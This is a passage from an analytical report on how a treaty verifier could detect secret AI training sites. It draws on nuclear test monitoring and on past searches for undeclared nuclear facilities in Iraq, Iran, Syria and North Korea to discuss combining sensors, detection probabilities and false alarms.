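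Shared false alarms are fairly easy to measure. The verifier could obtain power records for a random sample of 100 ordinary buildings that imagery had flagged. If 80% of all such buildings had heavy loads, the sample would usually show between 72% and 88%, far above the 10% expected if the signals were independent. Without such a sample, the verifier has to allow for the worst case, in which power and network data also flag all 500 of imagery's false alarms and so add nothing.

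Shared misses are much harder to measure, because a site that every channel misses usually stays unknown. The verifier could run a blind trial with sites that operators had declared under an agreement. If it picked 59 of them at random and each was flagged by at least one channel, it could be 95% confident that the combined miss rate for sites of that kind was below 5%. The result wouldn't apply to operators who were hiding, or to sites too small to declare.

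Nobody appears to have published either measurement for AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim of independence and the 80% used here are both assumptions, and the true figure could be between them or outside that range.

### More sites and more people

Splitting a training run across many sites makes each one harder to notice, but it gives the verifier more sites to find. Rahman expects an operator with hundreds or thousands of sites to need a much larger workforce to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of those workers could report the operation.

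Suppose each site independently has a 1% chance of discovery in a given year. With 34 sites, the chance that the verifier finds at least one is about 29% a year, or 50% over two years. With 4,706 sites, the verifier is practically certain to find at least one. Rahman also proposes basing reporting limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. He estimates that this would force an operator to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. With 170 sites instead of 34, the yearly chance of finding at least one would rise to about 82%.

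The sceptics' objection applies to this arithmetic too. The sites would probably share suppliers, managers and a cover story, so their chances of discovery wouldn't be independent. If there was a 50% chance that the cover story held up at every site, the chance of discovery couldn't exceed 50%, however many sites the operator had.

Finding one site may also be of limited use. Rahman thinks inspecting that site could produce evidence that exposes the others. But some newer training methods keep working when individual sites drop out, so he recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the suspected network.

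The best evidence that people will report violations comes from other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of any resulting penalty, and Rahman reports that its program has recovered billions of dollars. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to chip export violations. No one has yet tried such a program on secret AI training, and securities fraud is a crime that the whistleblower's own government wants to expose.

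The resources needed for concealment also depend on where a treaty sets its limit. To secretly exceed 10²⁶ operations, an operator would have to spend billions and run thousands of sites. To exceed 10²⁴, it would need two sites and probably only a handful of staff, so a verifier could expect little help from the extra spending or staff.

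## What nuclear test monitoring shows about combining sensors

Nobody has measured how often different signals from AI sites mislead a verifier at the same time, but analysts have compared different signals from nuclear tests for decades. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Analysts know when and where many of these explosions happened and which sensors recorded them, so they can check how well one kind of sensor makes up for the weaknesses of another.

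### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion from far away, but they also detected earthquakes, and seismologists couldn't always tell the two apart (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The governments couldn't agree on how many inspections a year were needed to settle doubtful cases, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

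American researchers were already trying to improve the seismology. Project Vela, which began in 1959, included building a worldwide network of standard seismometers and setting off nuclear and chemical explosions underground to learn what their signals looked like.

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Seismologists therefore use the ratio of compressional to shear wave strength to tell explosions from earthquakes, but one such ratio may not be enough. When seismologists studied North Korea's six declared tests and the small earthquakes that followed the last one, two ratios together separated the tests from the earthquakes better than either did alone.

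Experts can still disagree at first about whether an event was an explosion. After North Korea's 2017 test, China's earthquake agency suspected that a magnitude 3.4 event there was an explosion, while a South Korean official thought it was natural. The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reports that the head of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests considered the event unlikely to be man-made because it resembled a collapse recorded minutes after the test.

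### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't done so, including the United States and China. The organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs most of its sensor network, the International Monitoring System. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four types of station:

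| Type | Planned stations | What they measure | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground | Underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean | Underwater explosions |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases | Proof that an explosion was nuclear |

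Half of the radionuclide stations are meant to detect noble gases as well as particles. Sixteen laboratories support the network, and by February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of the 337 facilities. Each station digitally signs its data and has tamper detectors on its equipment, so a host country can't easily alter the data.

### How arrival times narrow the area

Compressional waves travel through the Earth's crust at roughly 6 km a second and shear waves at roughly 3.5. If the two arrive at a station 10 seconds apart, the source is about 84 km away, somewhere on a circle around the station. Circles from three stations cross near a single point. With many stations, analysts look for the place and time that best fit all the arrivals.

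If the errors in arrival times are independent and about equally large, the area in which the event could have happened should be roughly inversely proportional to the number of stations. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) gives figures for three North Korean tests. In 2006, 22 stations narrowed the location to 880 km². On that basis, 61 stations should have given about 317 km² in 2009, and 96 stations about 202 km² in 2013. The actual areas were smaller, at 265 and 181 km². The 2013 test was also stronger, which made its signals easier to time.

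Adding stations can't correct an error that they all share. To locate an explosion, analysts need a model of how fast seismic waves travel through each part of the Earth. If the model is wrong for one region, they may get a precise but wrong location. Explosions at known locations let them find and correct such errors.

Analysts can also get more from the stations they have. Older software reduced each recording to a list of detected arrivals before combining data from different stations. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a system that uses the full recordings instead. The paper reports that, in tests, the system found many more small events at the same precision and cut the average location error by a factor of four.

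### Why a location doesn't identify the event

Even knowing an explosion's exact location wouldn't show that it was nuclear. The network also recorded the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut, which was chemical. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) says a state could in theory pass off a small underground test as a conventional explosion if no detectable radioactive gas escaped. It also says seismologists can distinguish a single nuclear explosion from mining blasts, which usually consist of many charges fired in sequence.

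The best proof of an underground nuclear test is usually radioactive xenon. Fission produces it, and because it is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, it can seep through cracks in the rock. Xenon may take weeks to reach distant stations, whereas seismic waves arrive within minutes.

Xenon is much less useful for finding the location. Analysts use atmospheric transport models, which combine wind data with the time of a detection to trace the air back to places it could have come from. They can also run the models forward from a suspected source. Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* describes both methods. A backward calculation alone may leave a huge area and many possible release dates. If seismic data have supplied a place and a time, analysts can check whether gas released there could have reached the station when it did.

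Seismic and xenon data work well together because their false alarms have different causes. Earthquakes don't produce fission xenon, and the civil nuclear plants that release it don't shake the ground like an explosion. Both can still miss the same test, because a smaller explosion produces weaker seismic waves and less xenon.

### The North Korean tests of 2006, 2009 and 2013

The three tests show how the channels worked together as the network grew:

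| | October 2006 | May 2009 | February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations that recorded the waves | 22 | 61 | 96 |
| Estimated area | 880 km² | 265 km² | 181 km² |
| Noble-gas stations operating | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| Xenon linked to the test | After about two weeks | None | After about eight weeks |

Less than two hours after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, member states received an automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. No noble-gas station was nearby, but two weeks later one at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 km away, measured a raised level of xenon-133. Wind models showed that gas from North Korea could have arrived then. Analysts also had to consider whether the xenon came from Chalk River, a Canadian nuclear laboratory that was the main source of man-made xenon at Yellowknife.

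Researchers also used the seismic signal to decide where to send other equipment, a practice called cueing. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team took a mobile xenon sampler to South Korea and collected five samples between October 11 and 14.

The network was much better by 2009. Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* reports that the network had 22 noble-gas systems, including some near North Korea, in China, Japan and Russia. Yet none detected xenon from the test. More than 60 stations had located the source, but the CTBTO couldn't prove from its own data that the explosion was nuclear.

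Suppose the network finds xenon after half of nuclear tests and, by coincidence, after 5% of chemical explosions. Finding xenon would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a nuclear test. Finding none would have a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, so the missing xenon would only roughly halve the odds that North Korea's explosion was nuclear. Those odds were already high, because North Korea had announced a nuclear test and the alternative was that it had detonated thousands of tonnes of conventional explosive at once.

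After North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, CTBTO member states had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. A month later, the CTBTO had still not detected xenon. On April 7–8, a station at Takasaki, Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected two xenon isotopes, and a second station detected xenon a few days later.

The xenon isotopes decay at different rates, so their ratio indicates their age. The Arms Control Association's *IMS Detects Radioactive Gases From N. Korean Nuclear Test* reports that the gas detected at Takasaki came from fission at least 50 days earlier, which is consistent with the test 55 days before. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, 2014) concluded that the gas probably came from the February test and escaped about seven weeks later, in more than one release.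 The ratios didn't reveal what fissile material North Korea had used. If the CTBTO had stopped looking after a month, the 2013 test would have been recorded as another one with no xenon detected.

The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. That record alone is limited evidence of the network's reliability, because a network that detected only 61% of such tests would have a 5% chance of detecting six in a row. Better evidence comes from the physics of seismic waves and from the many earthquakes of similar strength that the stations record.

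### When one sensor stands alone

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a characteristic double flash. But the United States had no second signal that its experts agreed on, and they couldn't rule out a fault or disturbance at the satellite itself. In 1980 a White House panel of scientists judged that the flash was probably not nuclear and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite.

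Researchers later re-examined underwater sound recordings and reports of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep, and argued that these pointed to an explosion. Many people now believe that Israel carried out a test with South African help. The later evidence makes a test more likely, but the researchers already knew the date and approximate place, and with enough old records to search, some might fit by chance. In 2006, by contrast, the wind models gave analysts a more specific prediction to check, with a station and a likely arrival time.

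The opposite problem arose in May 2010, when stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radionuclides but no test had been announced. De Geer proposed in 2012 that North Korea had secretly carried out at least one small test. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) examined that possibility with wind models and calculations of xenon activity. Without an agreed seismic event to supply the time and place, the argument depended much more on the models.

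In February 2026, the US government claimed that China had carried out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on June 22, 2020, a claim that is still disputed. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the evidence included a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the site. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the event was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion.

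The CTBTO was less certain. Its network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It described the signals as two events, 12 seconds apart and far below that level, and couldn't determine their cause from these data alone. The locations it published for them are about 60 km apart, whereas it located the 2013 North Korean test to within about 8 km.

After China's alleged 2020 nuclear test at Lop Nur, NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, particularly at a single station, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite imagery analysis of China’s alleged 2020 nuclear test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive for or against the claim.

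Past tests at Lop Nor are of limited help with such a faint signal. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) counts ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Each whole step up in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the smallest test produced about 140 times as much as the 2020 event. The comparison works better for larger events. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of nuclear tests.

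Researchers are trying to extend the method to smaller explosions. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Which parts apply to AI data centers

Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Even the methods need some changes, because an explosion is brief and a data center may stand for decades. Analysts can connect a tremor in Korea with xenon in Canada because the dates fit. A verifier would have to match signals from data centers mainly by location, but would have more chances to collect them. It can photograph a building again next month, while a seismic station that was off during an explosion can't record it later.

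A bigger difficulty is that training has no known equivalent of xenon. Fission produces xenon isotopes in ratios that physicists can calculate, but a data center's heat and electrical load could come from many kinds of computing. Chip records and informants can help identify what a site is for, but neither is as conclusive as xenon.

Nuclear tests are also easier to monitor from a distance than data centers. Seismic waves and xenon cross borders, so the CTBTO could study North Korea's tests without a station there. Apart from satellite observations, most evidence about a data center is available only near the site or from companies and agencies in the same country.

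The base rate is even lower for nuclear tests. There have been fewer than 12 in the past three decades, while more than 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above occur in a typical year. That is less than one test for every 25,000 such earthquakes, compared with one training site per 1,000 buildings in the earlier example. Seismologists can cope with this partly because they have studied so many earthquakes. A verifier would need similarly good data on bitcoin mines, factories and ordinary data centers, and could start collecting that data before any agreement existed.

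Verifiers can also use different sensors for different tasks when looking for AI training sites. They can find suspicious buildings with images and power data, then check them using a second signal that is unlikely to give false positives for the same buildings. They should decide beforehand how much the absence of that signal counts against a building being a training site, based on how often it is absent at real ones. They also need a measured size limit, like the CTBTO's 500 tonnes, below which they report that they can't tell whether a building is a training site.

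Finally, a verifier can practise on staged cases. The CTBTO did this in Namibia in 2026, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. One team devised a scenario and planted evidence on the ground for inspectors to investigate, according to Chernenko's interview with the CTBTO's head, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. The blind trial suggested earlier would give an AI verifier's analysts similar practice.

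## What the search for undeclared nuclear facilities shows

A hidden nuclear plant resembles a hidden AI site more closely than a nuclear test does. It stays in one place for years, depends on special equipment and trained staff, and can look like an ordinary factory or military base from outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and since the 1990s it has also looked for plants that states haven't reported. The IAEA and national intelligence agencies have made real discoveries, but they have also raised serious false alarms.

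### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and confirmed that the fuel Iraq had declared for its research reactors was still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors didn't enter. The IAEA had the authority to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used them to search for undeclared sites.

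Intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), American agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they hadn't detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had pursued several enrichment methods since the early 1980s and had been much closer to a weapon than they had thought. One method used large electromagnets. The United States had given it up in the 1940s, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

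In early summer 1991, IAEA inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to a large programme. But it concealed much of its centrifuge work until 1995, when Hussein Kamil, the official who had ordered documents and equipment to be hidden, defected.

A verifier that inspected only declared AI clusters could repeat this mistake even inside a known data center, since the operator may not have reported every cluster there.

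### The Additional Protocol and the state-level approach

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its ordinary inspection agreement. The state then has to report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. If one country reports selling such equipment to another, inspectors can ask the buyer where it is.

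Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths to collect dust. Plants that process uranium release microscopic particles, and a laboratory can tell from a single particle whether the uranium has been enriched.

The IAEA combines these sources in its state-level approach, in which analysts assess a country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. They compare the country's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments. By the end of 2022, the IAEA had prepared such approaches for 133 states, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*. Some governments, led by Russia, have objected that the method gives the IAEA too much discretion and lets other states' intelligence influence its conclusions.

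The protocol is also voluntary. Syria and North Korea have never brought it into force, and Iran has applied it only for limited periods. The IAEA has therefore had the least access in the countries where suspicion was strongest.

### Acquisition path analysis

IAEA analysts decide where to look by working out how a state could get material for a weapon, whatever its intentions. In this process, called acquisition path analysis, they gather what they know about the state's nuclear industry and research, list the technically plausible routes, and assess how the state could complete each step. The state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, import material illegally, or combine these.

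One route runs through gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed:

| Step | Where it could leave traces |
|---|---|
| Obtain uranium | Mines, mills, import records |
| Convert it into a gas | A chemical plant, purchases of chemicals, uranium particles |
| Build centrifuges | Orders for strong alloys, magnets and balancing machines; specialist staff |
| Enrich the uranium | A suitable building, a steady electrical load, uranium particles |
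| Turn it into metal | Furnaces, workshops, uranium particles |

The state has to complete every step undetected, so a verifier can have a good chance of catching it even if it is unlikely to notice any particular step. If the verifier has a 30% chance of detecting each of the five steps, and those chances are independent, it has an 83% chance of detecting at least one. A state with a declared civil industry could do the first two steps largely in the open, which would leave three to hide and lower the verifier's chance to 66%.

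Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, a program the IAEA developed to make this analysis more consistent. Analysts use it to set detection targets for individual steps so that coverage of the whole path meets a goal. The result still depends on the analysts' judgement of how long each step would take, which is uncertain and open to bias. A list of paths can also omit the one a state takes, as Iraq's electromagnets illustrate.

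For an AI site, the steps would be to acquire chips, find a building, supply power and cooling, hire engineers and run the training job. A country with a large AI industry already does all five openly. Its only secret steps might be diverting some chips and using them for a forbidden run, so this method would help much less there than in a country starting from nothing.

### Natanz

The public case against Natanz, in central Iran, began in August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility there. The group called the site a fuel plant, a description that was at best incomplete. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used commercial satellite images to argue that the site was probably an enrichment plant.

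IAEA inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. They found a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges, and unfinished underground halls for tens of thousands more. Inspectors had taken six months to confirm the exiles' public accusation, but Iran had been acquiring centrifuge technology since the 1980s. Foreign intelligence services may have known about Natanz before the exiles named it, in which case the delay before confirmation was longer than six months.

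Iran hadn't necessarily broken the rules by keeping Natanz secret. Under the version of the reporting rules it then followed, it had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA did find breaches in other matters, such as Iran's failure to report uranium it had imported.

Environmental samples then raised a new suspicion because they contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never made. Iran said the particles came from contaminated second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and in 2005 the IAEA judged that the evidence tended to support this for most of them. Even a signature as specific as enriched uranium could raise a false alarm, and inspectors needed about two years to explain this one.

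### Al Kibar

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said in April 2008 that it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor of North Korean design. They said their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images before the bombing but couldn't establish its purpose until they obtained photographs from inside.

The IAEA learned of the allegation only after the bombing, and Syria had levelled the site by the end of October 2007. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains how they reached a conclusion without the building, using four kinds of evidence:

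- **Images.** Commercial photographs from 2001 to 2007 showed a building about the right size for a 25 MW reactor like the one at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Pictures taken just after the bombing showed internal structures that matched a reactor's.
- **Cooling.** Pumps and pipes could carry enough river water to cool 25 MW and return it downstream. Syria said that the pumps served a water treatment plant 5 km away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing.
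- **Purchases.** Syria had tried to buy large quantities of graphite, which this type of reactor contains, and had bought barite, which can improve radiation shielding in concrete. It said the barite was for hospitals, whereas the shipping papers said acid filtration. Syria's atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing.
- **Samples.** Dust from the site contained uranium that someone had processed. Syria blamed Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely from the particles' shape and distribution. There was also graphite, but the particles were too small for a purity test.

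Syria had an innocent explanation for most of these findings, but a different one for each. The sources were also partly independent. Two governments had supplied the most revealing pictures, and if they had been wrong or dishonest, all the analysis of those pictures would have been wrong too. The IAEA therefore bought a separate radar image, which matched the pictures within the limits of its resolution. Its own inspectors collected the dust and examined the pumps.

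In May 2011, three years and eight months after the building was bombed, the IAEA concluded that it was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month, the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its inspection agreement, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The IAEA didn't have the same evidence for three other sites that allegedly supported the reactor. Syria never let inspectors into them, and the IAEA couldn't say what they were for.

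### Fordow

Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. On September 21, 2009, it told the IAEA that it was building a new plant but gave few details. Four days later, the American, French and British leaders announced the plant's location. American officials said they had followed the site for several years and had evidence from several sources, but they published little about which sources had revealed its purpose.

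Inspectors visited about a month later and found a plant designed for roughly 3,000 centrifuges, with none installed. Outsiders had therefore identified Fordow before it could enrich uranium, which makes it the clearest success among these cases.

Satellite images were more useful for dating the site than for identifying it. Iran said that work had begun in the second half of 2007, but archived images bought by the IAEA showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The date affected whether Iran had broken its reporting duties. Iran had agreed in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, then announced in 2007 that it no longer accepted that rule. The IAEA maintained that Iran couldn't withdraw on its own.

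### Kumchang-ri

Analysts also relied on images of tunnels at Kumchang-ri, in north-western North Korea. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* dates the first suspicious pictures, of tunnels and pipelines under construction, to 1989. Analysts later determined that the military crew working there had also built Yongbyon. Some believed, based on the volume of excavated soil, that the tunnels could hold a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant. They interpreted nearby dams and the pipeline as parts of a cooling system.

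A secret reactor would have broken the 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its work at Yongbyon. Mike Chinoy, writing for CNN (2013), reports that American agencies disagreed about the evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, was certain the site was nuclear. Sandy Berger, then national security adviser, recalled DIA analysts saying the hole was perfectly suited to a reactor. Another senior official saw innocent explanations for nearly everything the analysts pointed to.

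The New York Times reported the suspicion in August 1998, and the claims grew. That October, a South Korean opposition politician said the North would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*. He cited the electric wiring, the dam and the presence of elite engineers as proof.

North Korea first demanded $300 million for access but settled for food. Accounts of the amount differ, and the Arms Control Association notes that Washington insisted most of its food aid was purely humanitarian. According to the State Department's account of the visit, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), a team of 14 Americans spent two days in May 1999 criss-crossing the tunnels, measuring and filming every underground area. The team found that almost all the tunnels were bare rock,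 with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

The underground site turned out to be unsuitable for a reactor, although it had been thought perfect for one. FAS reports that the US government also concluded that it was poorly designed for extracting plutonium, although North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels still empty in May 2000, according to the US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

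Nobody outside North Korea seems to know what the site was for. NTI mentions a defector's claim that it vented fumes from a uranium plant about 30 km away, but the claim reached South Korea through a translated Chinese report and appears to be unconfirmed.

One large underground military project could explain all the signs at Kumchang-ri, even though they looked like separate pieces of evidence. North Korea has many such sites, and tunnels, spoil heaps, water supplies and guards would have been common at them, so each of these signs should have had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The construction crew was a better clue, but military builders also work on projects other than reactors. Gary Samore had urged the White House to treat the site as a serious issue. He told Chinoy it was the biggest mistake of his career as a civil servant.

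### Iraq in 2002–2003

The evidence at Kumchang-ri came mainly from images. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts had intercepted equipment, purchase records and human sources as well as images. In October 2002 most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they stated with high confidence that it had biological weapons. The WMD Commission found them "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

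The nuclear judgement rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy in 2001. The CIA and the DIA thought they were for centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes for a conventional rocket, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy, which had the US government's best nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for rockets, and so did the IAEA.

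The CIA was more confident because the Army's experts on conventional weapons also considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But they didn't know the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket or of the Italian one that Iraq had copied, so their agreement with the CIA added almost nothing. After the war, investigators found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. They did find some puzzles, such as Iraq's willingness to accept lower-quality tubes for the same rockets, so the question was harder than it looks in hindsight.

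The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It pointed to purchases of magnets and other equipment, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The equipment also had ordinary uses, and the reports of a uranium deal with Niger came from forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the overall conclusion.

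#### One source that looked like four

The judgement about biological weapons depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, but American officers couldn't question him directly and the DIA didn't try to check his reliability.

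Three other people each provided one report that seemed to confirm Curveball's story. One retracted his account after the invasion. In 2002, the CIA and a foreign service judged another to be a fabricator. The DIA issued a warning about him but didn't withdraw his report, so analysts used it again within months. The WMD Commission also calls the third source problematic, though the details are secret. The CIA withdrew Curveball's own reports in May 2004.

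False confidence about biological weapons then spread to chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that chemical weapons specialists had been moving towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Policymakers read the two judgements separately, although much of the judgement about chemical weapons rested on the one about biological weapons.

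#### Uncertainty that disappeared along the way

The commission calls a related mistake "layering", which means building one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. For instance, analysts inferred from movements at ammunition depots that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, then inferred from this that it had recently made more. Suppose they were 70% sure of the first step and, if it was right, 70% sure of the second. They should have been only 49% sure that the movements reflected new production. If a report presents the first step as a fact, its readers will take the figure to be 70%.

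The analysts also misread images because they were not told how much satellite coverage had increased. The United States more than doubled its coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts interpreted the additional pictures of activity as additional activity. If trucks stand outside a depot one day in ten, photographs on 100 days will show them about 10 times, and photographs on 200 days about 20 times. An AI verifier that starts watching a suspicious building more often has to allow for this, or the building will look busier even if activity there hasn't changed.

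#### A theory that nothing could count against

These errors all pointed towards hidden weapons because analysts already believed Iraq had them. Before 1991, Iraq had fooled them about its biological weapons as well as its nuclear programme. They had estimated that it might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but it later admitted to more than 30,000. By 2002 they were determined not to underestimate it again. The WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable to suspect hidden weapons, but found that the suspicion grew so strong that analysts required proof that Iraq didn't have them.

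Analysts explained missing evidence as successful concealment. When images from 2001 contradicted Curveball's account, they blamed Iraqi deception, and the CIA called the rocket explanation for the tubes a likely cover story. This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability, because failing to find expected evidence has to lower the odds that the suspected activity took place, even if only slightly. The same rule applies to the missing xenon after North Korea's 2009 test.

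Inspectors were collecting better evidence by then. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began that month. American investigators, who could then search the whole country, did not publish the same conclusion until 2004.

### The record and its missing cases

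| Case | What raised the suspicion | What settled it | Time from suspicion to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Defectors and other intelligence after the Gulf War | Inspectors with unusually wide access, then documents after a defection | Months to the first admission, about four years to a fuller one | Large secret programme |
| Natanz | An exile group, then images | Inspectors | 6 months from the public claim | Enrichment plants |
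| Al Kibar | Images, then photographs from inside, according to American officials | Images, purchases, site infrastructure and samples | 3 years 8 months from the bombing | Very likely a reactor |
| Fordow | Intelligence from several sources, mostly unpublished | Iran's admission, then inspectors | Several years, according to American officials | Enrichment plant |
| Kumchang-ri | Images and the identity of the construction crew | Visitors who measured the tunnels | About 10 years from the first images, 9 months from the press report | No nuclear facility |
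| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Tubes, human sources and past deception | Investigators after the invasion | About 3½ years from the discovery of the tubes | No revived programme |

Satellite images alone did not establish what a site was for in any of these cases. At Al Kibar and Fordow, they showed that something was there, but analysts apparently needed other sources to identify it. Access settled most of the cases, whether the suspicion was right or wrong. The two false alarms took as long to resolve as the real discoveries, so a verifier can't use the length of a dispute to tell them apart.

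This table can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the only real programmes it can include are those that outsiders eventually found. It lists four, which would be 80% of the total if there were five programmes in all but 20% if there were 20, and the table would look the same in either case.

A disclosure in 2010 suggests that lists like this one do miss some facilities. North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American nuclear scientist, a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, probably the most closely watched nuclear complex in the world, in a building where IAEA inspectors had worked until April 2009. No government had publicly reported the plant. If North Korea had not revealed it, it might have stayed off such lists for years.

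The false-alarm rate is also unknown. Intelligence agencies presumably drop many suspicions after a second look, and those rarely become public. The false alarm at Kumchang-ri is famous because it reached the newspapers and caused a diplomatic crisis.

Iraq is a partial exception, because outsiders twice gained access to the country and its records and could check their earlier beliefs against what they found. American agencies had greatly underestimated Iraq's programmes in 1990 and greatly overestimated them in 2002, and the first error helped to cause the second. But two comparisons from one country are far too few to estimate an error rate.

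### Centrifuge plants and data centers

A large data center should be much easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes very roughly 5,000 separative work units, a measure of enrichment effort, and centrifuges use roughly 50 to 200 kWh per unit. A plant that made one bomb's worth a year would draw about 30 to 115 kW on average and could fit in a building of several hundred square metres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 10 to 15 MW, at least 85 times as much. The record of searches for centrifuge plants may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to finding large AI sites.

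Al Kibar is closer in scale. Its reactor would have released about 25 MW of heat, as much as 17,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents would. American analysts could see the building but, by their own account, didn't know what it was. The reactor had never run, so there was no heat to detect, whereas an AI site would give off heat once it was operating.

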